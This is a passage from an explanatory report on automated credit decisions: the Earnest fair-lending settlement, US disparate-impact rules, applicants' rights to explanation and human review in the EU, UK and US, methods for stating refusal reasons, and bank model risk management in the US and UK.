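The attorney general also said that Earnest gave its underwriters too much discretion. Written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from the model, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override its decisions and prices themselves. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no established way to record them. Its guidance listed factors to consider over five pages but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a lower rate to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the model's score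 called for a higher one. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results, and employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

These human choices then shaped the models. Staff had picked the refinancing model's variables and weights without firm procedures for checking whether these predicted default. The attorney general alleged that Earnest then designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions. A model trained to copy a bank's underwriters can reproduce their prejudices along with their skill. Training the model on repayments avoids copying the underwriters directly, although they still determine which applicants have a repayment record.

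Earnest allegedly did not test its models for disparate impact or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and the green-card rule, and to test its models and automatic refusal rules for fair lending every year. It must also train its underwriters in fair-lending law, review their decisions annually, control their overrides and keep records of their decisions for at least four years.

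### Disparate impact in US law after 2026

Since Earnest settled, the US government has withdrawn its support for disparate-impact claims in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the 1974 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) through Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to lending.

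An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) from the NCLC, a consumer-law organisation. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B, and it received roughly 64,500 comments, HousingWire reported. It published the final rule, largely unchanged from the proposal, on 22 April 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule, effective 21 July 2026, states that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims.

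Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce the law, and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An email telling staff to refuse Black applicants would be direct evidence, but a model that penalises them through a proxy may leave no such evidence.

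Courts may still disagree with the new rule. NCLC argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

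The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015. State law also still matters. Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under its own consumer protection act. The new rule would make the allegations that depended on ECOA harder to sustain, but the attorney general also alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate was unfair and deceptive under state law.

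For federal regulators, the rule removes only one side of the conflict that Coots and colleagues describe. The CFPB will no longer treat a miscalibrated model as an ECOA violation merely because women pay too much relative to their risk, but lenders still may not add sex to the model to correct its prices.

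## What applicants can demand: human review, reasons and appeal

Discrimination law protects groups, but an applicant whom a bank has just refused usually wants to know why and wants someone to look at the case again. Suppose Clara applies online for the £8,000 loan, or its equivalent in euros or dollars, and the bank's system refuses her within seconds, which she suspects is a mistake. The table shows what she can demand in December 2026, depending on where she lives.

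| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An explanation of how the bank used her data | Information about the decision and, on request, its logic | The specific main reasons for the refusal |
| Review by a person | Yes, if automated processing played a part in the credit assessment | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision | No general right |
| The loan itself | No | No | No |

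### The EU: when a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the restriction covers Clara's case.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. This restriction applies even if Clara never complains. A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

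Lenders often buy scores from credit reference agencies, which makes it less clear who took the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

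The CJEU rejected that argument and held that a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, OQ could have been left without an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain an automated decision and the lender would usually not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a low score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU's ruling depended on this finding. A score from the same agency might therefore count as a decision at a bank that refuses 97% of low scorers, but not at one that approves 40% of them. The CJEU did not specify what percentage of refusals would be enough.

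The judgment makes it risky for a lender to rely on a nominal human signature. If an employee signs every refusal but almost always follows the agency's score, the score can still count as the decision. The CJEU did not rule on a bank's own reviewer checking the bank's own model. But European data protection authorities had already said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that token human involvement does not avoid Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Since reviewers often miss a model's errors, a bank would be wise to keep evidence of what its reviewers do.

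### What counts as an explanation

A right to contest the decision is of little use to Clara if she does not know what the bank got wrong. The CJEU ruled on this problem in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another company that assesses creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

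An expert working for the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data assigned the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the company's explanation.

The CJEU agreed that CK had a right to an explanation. A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

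For Clara, such an explanation might be that the bank would have approved her if her annual income had been £24,000 instead of zero. She could then see that the bank had the wrong figure. If all the recorded facts were right, she could learn from the same kind of explanation what to change, but not whether the model predicted default well.

A company cannot avoid explaining itself just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was involved.

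### A right to review where a person was already involved

If an underwriter had genuinely considered Clara's file alongside the model's score, the decision would not be solely automated, and Article 22 would give her no right to a second review. The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), closes this gap for most consumer loans. Its Article 18 gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data.

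Clara can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay and inform her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The directive also bars lenders from using social network data or basing the assessment only on credit history.

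The directive gave EU countries until 20 November 2025 to pass national laws and required them to apply those laws from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Clara would be among the first applicants to benefit. A directive works through national law, so if her country is late, she might have to rely on the GDPR for now.

The lender does the review itself, and Article 18 neither sets a deadline nor requires a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. The reviewer can't waive the credit test, because the lender may grant the loan only if the assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to repay. The directive also does not cover mortgages or loans to businesses.

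### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates how suppliers build AI systems and how banks use them. It classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores. In May 2026 the European Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on that classification. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the guidelines cover scoring for consumer loans and mortgages, whether the lender or another company supplies the model. A system that only sets prices is not high-risk, but one that combines pricing with credit scoring is.

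A bank cannot easily avoid the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by arguing that its AI only advises. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that the act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply to profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. Predicting from personal data whether an applicant will repay a loan is profiling.

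A separate exception covers fraud detection, but the Commission reads it narrowly, requiring fraud detection to be the system's main purpose. A tool that checks whether Clara's payslips are forged would qualify, but a credit-scoring model that also flags suspicious applications would not. According to DLA Piper, the exception does not cover money-laundering checks, though these are usually outside the high-risk category because they do not assess creditworthiness. None of this affects the GDPR, so if a fraud system automatically freezes Clara's account, that may still be a decision under Article 22.

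Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias. The bank must assign the task to people with the necessary skills. Only the supplier has a duty to enable awareness, even though the way the bank organises the work can also cause automation bias. If a bank gives its reviewers 500 cases a week, an on-screen warning from the supplier won't solve the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce because it is often impossible to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

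This kind of oversight does not give Clara a right to have anyone look at her file, and it is not yet compulsory. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for credit scoring and similar systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old scoring model for years without following the new rules.

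Clara might also look to Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the bank must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the decision, but it doesn't include a right to a review. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

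It is unclear whether Clara can use Article 86 yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and postpones only parts of Chapter III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the delay as limited to that chapter. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to be in force. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, and a bank could argue that until they apply, no system is high-risk and Article 86 requires no explanation. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Clara would do better to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 may eventually matter more for mortgages.

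The GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which were still under negotiation when White & Case reported on them after the AI Act changes took effect.

### The UK: fewer limits, similar safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A bank no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to fully automate a significant decision. It can rely on almost any lawful basis for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

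In practice, the new rules change little for loan applications, because UK banks could already argue that an automated decision was necessary for the contract. The rules more strongly affect decisions that customers have not asked for, such as a cut to a credit limit.

The bank must still give Clara information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The act does not fully define that phrase, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. It also lets ministers make regulations about which cases count.

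An employee who sees Clara's score beside the word "decline" and clicks to confirm is unlikely to be meaningfully involved in the decision. An employee who reads her bank statements, can phone her and has the authority to approve the loan almost certainly is. Many reviewers fall between the two, with some authority but only four minutes for each case. The SCHUFA judgment might help a UK court decide, but the court would not have to follow it because the CJEU gave it after Brexit.

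The test also gives the bank an incentive to add a reviewer who does just enough for the review to count as meaningful. Clara has a statutory right to have a person look again only if the refusal was fully automated, so she loses that right even if the reviewer is no better than the model. An applicant with new evidence could therefore be better off after a fully automated refusal than after a hurried human one.

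Clara has other options in either case. A UK lender that refuses her because of information from a credit reference agency must say so and name the agency. She can then check her file and ask for corrections. If the bank doesn't resolve her complaint, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free and independent body that settles disputes with financial firms. It can examine whether the bank treated her fairly, but it generally leaves decisions about acceptable risk to lenders.

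### The US: reasons without a reviewer

US federal law gives Clara no general right to have a person review her application. But under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses her must normally send her an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The notice must either give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just write that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards.

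If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors that lowered that score. Clara can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors with the agency. The agency may correct the report, but the lender does not have to reconsider the loan.

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It also held that a lender may not tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. Circulars only set out how the bureau reads the law, and the bureau has withdrawn much of its guidance since 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B,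 so it does not depend on the circulars. The 2026 rule that removed the effects test left this duty in place.

Colorado has come closest to granting a broader right. Its 2024 AI law would have let people appeal adverse decisions in areas including lending, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so Clara cannot rely on either law in December 2026.

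### Turning points into reasons

Suppose Clara's bank uses a scorecard with three factors and a cut-off of 110 points, and she scores 95. The bank could rank its reasons for refusing her by comparing her points on each factor with the maximum, or with the average among applicants who passed by a small margin.

| Factor | Clara's points | Maximum | Shortfall from maximum | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall from that average |
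|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 50 | 15 | 48 | 13 |
| Recent enquiries | 40 | 45 | 5 | 42 | 2 |
| Total | 95 | 155 | 60 | 115 | 20 |

Clara's shortfalls from the maximum are 40, 15 and 5, so by that measure the bank's first reason would be that she uses too much of her card limits. If the bank compares her with people who only just got the loan, the main reason is her short credit history. Most of those people also use their cards heavily, so card use does little to explain why they passed and she failed.

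The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing applicants with those at or slightly above the cut-off, or with the average of all applicants. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. In this example, comparing an applicant with the maximum gives a different main reason from comparing them with people who barely passed, so a bank that uses the maximum would need to check its results against one of the suggested methods.

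Clara needs 15 more points to get the loan, and she can't work out how to gain them from either ranking. Enquiries, which are records of lenders checking her file, can add at most five. A longer credit history could add all 15 but might take years. Paying down her cards could add up to 40 within a month or two, so the most useful advice for her concerns card debt, which one method ranks first and the other second.

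### Reasons from machine-learning models

A scorecard adds points for each factor separately, but in a machine-learning model such as gradient boosting, the effect of one factor can depend on others. There may then be no single correct number for how much each factor contributed.

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a model that gives a typical approved borrower a 6% probability of default and Clara 21%. Heavy card use adds 4 percentage points. A short credit history alone adds 2, and several recent enquiries alone add 1. Having both adds a further 8, because people who are new to credit and apply to many lenders at once default much more often. The table shows three ways to attribute the 15-point gap to these factors.

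| Method | Card use | Short history | Recent enquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the typical borrower and change one fact to match Clara's | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Start with Clara and change one fact to match the typical borrower's | 4 | 10 | 9 | 23 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The method changes the facts one after another in every possible order and averages the effect of each. In half the orders, Clara's short history comes before her enquiries and adds 2 points, and in the other half it comes after them and adds 10, so its Shapley value is 6. The values always add up to the whole gap, which is one reason banks like them. The popular SHAP software estimates them for models with hundreds of variables, where trying every order would take too long.

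All three methods describe the same model accurately, but the first ranks card use as the main reason and the other two rank it last. If Clara's notice lists card use first and she pays off her cards, her probability of default will fall only to 17%, above the loan's 11.8% cut-off, and the bank will refuse her again. If she instead stops applying for credit until the enquiries no longer count, it will fall to 12%, still just above the cut-off. Doing both would lower it to 8% and the bank would approve her, but she could not learn that from a ranking of single reasons.

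Methods also disagree because facts about an applicant are related. To measure the effect of a short credit history, a method has to replace it with a different one. If Clara is 22, giving her a typical 20-year history creates an applicant who could not exist, and the model's prediction for such a person may mean little. A method that uses only realistic combinations avoids this, but may attribute part of the effect to her age or to other facts linked to her history.

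How a bank groups its variables can change the ranking too. Suppose a model has five measures of card use that each add 1 point to the risk, and one measure of credit history that adds 3. Credit history comes first if the bank ranks each measure separately, but card use comes first if the bank groups its five measures, because together they add 5 points.

A bank could avoid much of this by using a model that scores each factor separately and adds up the scores, but it might lose accuracy. In Liu's study, a Chinese lender would have earned much less with the simple additive model than with the tree-based one. A bank that keeps the more complex model should at least decide in advance how it will select the reasons it gives, so that staff can't choose whichever sound most respectable. It can also test its notices by changing the facts they name and checking whether the model would then approve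 the applicant.

### What an appeal can correct

Appeals work best against wrong data. If the bank read Clara's income as zero, or an agency put someone else's missed payment on her file, she can correct the error with a document. A reviewer can also consider facts the model never had, such as a signed contract for a better job. Correcting errors and supplying new facts are much easier if Clara knows why the bank refused her, so the rights to an explanation and to a review are more useful together.

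An appeal is much less likely to help if the data are right and complete. Most applicants rejected just above the cut-off would have repaid, but none of them can prove it in advance, and a reviewer who rereads the same file cannot tell which ones would have.

This also affects what a right to review costs. In the earlier loan example, sending an applicant with a 20% probability of default to a skilled underwriter lost the bank £96 on average, so the bank would not choose to do it. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 30,000, and 5% of those refused ask for a review. If nobody brought new facts and all 1,500 reviews lost £96 each, the total would be £144,000, or £1.44 per application. Some reviews would probably bring new facts, and those would lose less or even make money. Cost is therefore a weak argument against offering reviews for consumer loans, unless far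 more people ask for them.

Banks rarely publish how often they reverse refusals of credit. One exception is a UK scheme, started in 2011, that let small businesses appeal against refusals by the largest banks. Its independent reviewer, Russel Griggs, reported that banks changed their decision in about 40% of first-year appeals. This evidence is old and covers only business lending. It also doesn't show that 40% of all refusals were wrong, since firms with a good case were more likely to appeal. If, for example, 2% of refused applicants appealed and 40% of them succeeded, the bank would change only 0.8% of its refusals.

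A low number of appeals doesn't prove that a bank's decisions are good, but even a few appeals can reveal a fault that affects many people. The bank whose software read blank income fields as zero wrongly refused 3,000 applicants. If 1% of them appealed, staff would see 30 files with the same error. They could correct only those 30, which would leave 2,970 people wrongly refused, or they could also search for every other file with a blank income field.

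## Who answers for the decision inside the bank

When a few appeals reveal that a bank's software has refused 3,000 people because it treated blank income fields as zero, the bank has to work out who should have prevented the error. Banks try to settle such questions in advance through model risk management. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model.

### One credit model and the people responsible for it

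Suppose a bank builds a new model to estimate the probability of default on its £8,000 personal loans. Job titles vary, but a large bank might divide the work like this.

| Role | What they check | What they record | What they can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner, such as the head of personal lending | Whether staff use the model only for the loans it was built for | Permitted uses, the cut-off, policy rules and overrides | Tighten the cut-off, refer more cases or stop using the model |
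| Developers | Data quality, and predictions on loans kept out of the training data | Data sources, assumptions, test results and every version of the code | Correct or rebuild the model |
| Independent validators | Whether the design suits the purpose and the test results hold up | Each weakness, its severity and a deadline for fixing it | Recommend limits or rejection |
| Approval committee | Whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable | Its decision, conditions and any dissent | Approve, restrict or withdraw the model |
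| Internal audit | Whether everyone above followed the bank's policy | A report to the board's audit committee | Take unresolved problems to the board |
| Board | Whether the bank's total model risk is acceptable | Minutes and risk limits | Change the limits, the budget or the managers |

The business owner answers for how the bank uses the model, even if they could not have built it. If the lending team starts using it for £40,000 home-improvement loans, the developers' tests no longer support its predictions, and the owner is responsible for the mistake. Auditors might check whether the developers met a June deadline for fixing a weakness that validators found in March, but they don't rebuild the model.

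In the case of the blank income fields, more than one person could have stopped the error. The developers introduced it, but the validators could have found it before launch by submitting a few applications with the field blank. After launch, the business owner should have asked why the refusal rate had risen by three percentage points. A bank that holds only the developers responsible will fix the software but may miss the next fault of this kind.

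### What triggers a restriction

The bank should agree on the triggers before launch, because a manager whose team profits from a model has a reason to explain away bad results later. Suppose the bank makes 2,500 loans with a predicted default rate of 4%, or 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely push the total above 120. The bank might require an investigation at 120 defaults and a restriction at 140, such as sending every new application from the affected group to an underwriter.

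If 131 borrowers default, the validators investigate. They may find that one large employer closed, or that the model underestimates risk everywhere. In the second case, the bank can multiply the model's predictions by 1.31 until the developers rebuild it. A predicted risk of 10% would then become 13.1%, above the 11.8% cut-off, and the bank would refuse the loan. If such corrections keep failing, the committee should withdraw the model, which is much easier if the bank has kept the previous model in working order.

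Defaults can take a year to appear, so banks also watch for changes in who applies. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the bank built the model:

Index = sum over all bands of (current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

Suppose the share of applicants in the riskiest band rises from 20% to 35%, while the middle band falls from 50% to 45% and the safest from 30% to 20%. The population stability index is then 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is large, so 0.13 is worth a closer look. The model may still be right about each applicant. The index can also stay at zero in a recession if the same kinds of people apply but more of them lose their jobs.

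Neither trigger detects false rejections, so the bank also needs to track refusal rates and successful appeals.

### Reconstructing a refusal a year later

Suppose the bank refuses Clara in December 2026 and she complains in December 2027. By then the bank has a new version of the model, and her credit file has changed. The table shows what the bank might find if it reran her application in four ways, with the cut-off at 11.8%.

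| Model | Data | Probability of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 14% | Decline |
| Original | Original, with her income corrected | 8% | Approve |
| Current | Original | 13% | Decline |
| Current | Current | 7% | Approve |

The first run reproduces the original result, which confirms that the bank's records are complete. The second shows that a wrong income figure caused that result. If the bank had kept only its current model and data, it could only have told Clara that she would get the loan today.

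To do the first two runs, the bank must have saved her application, her credit file as it stood that day, and the versions of the model and of the software that prepared its data. It also needs the probability the model produced, the cut-off and policy rules then in force, and the reasons the bank gave her. To prove that any underwriter who reviewed the case did more than click a button, the bank should know who it was, what was on their screen, how long they had the file open, what they changed and whether they had the authority to approve the loan.

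US lenders generally have to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to assess it for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. That would cover Clara's complaint, but the rule doesn't explicitly require lenders to keep an old model in working order.

### The US guidance of April 2026

For 15 years, US banks organised this work around SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

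Under the new guidance, the amount of checking depends heavily on a model's materiality, which combines its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Models whose purpose is to manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. A model that approves £500 million of loans a year is highly material. If a model predicts who will open a marketing email, the bank may only need to list it and watch for wider use.

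Validation normally comes before a model's first use. Validators assess whether the design is sound. If a model is hard to analyse in theory, they may instead compare its results with another model's. Outcomes analysis then compares predictions with what happened, as in the example of the 131 defaults. Monitoring continues as long as the bank uses the model. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the agencies recommend telling users about its limitations and restricting or closely watching its use.

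The guidance keeps effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious fault but cannot delay a profitable launch does not provide effective challenge. But the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. This lets a small team use a skilled reviewer from elsewhere in the bank, though that reviewer may be reluctant to block a close colleague's project.

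The agencies now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is narrower than their 2011 definition, which covered adverse consequences in general. If a model wrongly refuses 3,000 people who would each have earned the bank £800, the bank loses £2.4 million of profit that never appears in its accounts as a loss. A bank that looks only for recorded losses could overlook the error, although it would still have duties to applicants under other laws.

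The new guidance also gives less attention to the responsibilities of a bank's leaders than the 2011 guidance, which set out duties for the board and senior management. The new text recommends that banks identify the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model, but does not mention the board.

### Which banks and systems the guidance leaves out

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models, such as a $5 billion bank that makes most of its loans through an automated website.

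Under the guidance, simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them do not count as models. The guidance therefore does not cover a policy rule that refuses anyone with no recorded income, even though such a rule could refuse thousands of people by mistake.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a language model reads Clara's payslip and passes her income to a gradient-boosting model that estimates her risk. The guidance covers only the second model, although a misread payslip could lead to the refusal. The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out.

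Even a bank the guidance covers does not have to follow it. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank merely because nobody has validated its loan model for three years. In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

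That exception narrowed in August, when the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule that raised the standard for calling a practice unsafe or unsound and for issuing formal criticism, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). Together, the two changes make it harder for examiners to intervene before a weakness in a bank's controls causes serious damage.

### What else the agencies withdrew

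The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded a 2021 statement on models used in money-laundering checks, the OCC's handbook on model risk, and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had covered overrides. The new guidance does not mention overrides, so it gives banks no advice on measuring whether their underwriters improve on a model.

In the same bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". Regulators use these requests to gather evidence before deciding on new rules or guidance. As of 2 December 2026, the OCC's list of *2026 bulletins* (2026) did not include such a request.

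However, the OCC (2026) published a framework on 4 November to help its examiners assess AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" in line with a presidential order. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems missing from the April guidance. The OCC suggests judging a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its sophistication. A bank may also name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks.

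### The dispute over lighter supervision

Critics worry that regulators have stepped back just as banks adopt systems that are harder to check. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April guidance leaves bankers on their own to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the higher bar for criticising banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the senator's warning that this bar could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

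The agencies argue that the new approach better suits the differences between banks. A community bank with one simple scorecard gains little from the same checks as a bank with 2,000 models, and its staff may spend their time on paperwork instead of looking at defaults. Detailed rules for generative AI could also be out of date within months. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, makes the related argument that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

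Supervision has also continued. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for their examiners in September. Many of those banks are well below the $30 billion mark.

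Defenders of the change have a good case for small banks and simple models. Their case is weaker for a large bank with a highly material credit model, where skipping validation could harm many people before losses appear. Banks that validate models because it saves them money will probably keep doing so much as they do now, so the change matters most at banks that validated models mainly because an examiner might ask.

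### The UK: a named senior manager

British supervisors rely more on naming the person responsible. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its own model risk principles (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly.

| | US guidance (2026) | UK principles (2023) |
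|---|---|---|
| Main banks covered | Those with over $30 billion in assets | Those allowed to use their own models to calculate capital |
| Person responsible | Individuals responsible for key activities | A senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk management |
| Board | No mention | Approves the framework and sets the appetite for model risk |
| Complex rules that are not statistical models | Excluded | Banks should consider similar controls if the rules matter to business decisions |
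| Generative AI | Excluded | No exclusion |

Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, says that the UK principles are not tied to any particular technology, but that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. In October 2025 the PRA discussed with chief risk officers how to apply the principles to machine learning, including how to explain and validate models. It planned to build on them in 2026.

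The senior manager's responsibility has legal force under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.

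Suppose two managers approve the same faulty loan model. One read the validators' report, asked why nobody had tested for missing data and delayed the launch until somebody had. The other signed a 200-page pack without asking anything. If the model later fails, only the first manager has a good defence, even though the form records the same approval from both.

In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to them. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 under the regime. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the supplier running the system, and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a vendor's word that its credit model works would be in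 a similar position. Such penalties against individuals are rare, which may weaken their effect on other managers.

### The Treasury Committee's deadline

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they are responsible for. Breeden rejected the criticism on behalf of the Bank of England, citing its model risk principles, surveys and meetings with firms.

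Later, in the summer, the FCA released a review of AI in retail finance. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) places the review in the context of the MPs' criticism. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' tests of AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says the examples help firms apply the existing rules.

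On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

It is debatable whether this meets the committee's demand. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. Reminding senior managers that they are responsible does not show them which checks would count as reasonable. But a fixed list could encourage them to complete it and stop thinking. A few worked examples of managers who did and did not do enough would help without becoming a checklist.

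### Does a signature make someone accountable?

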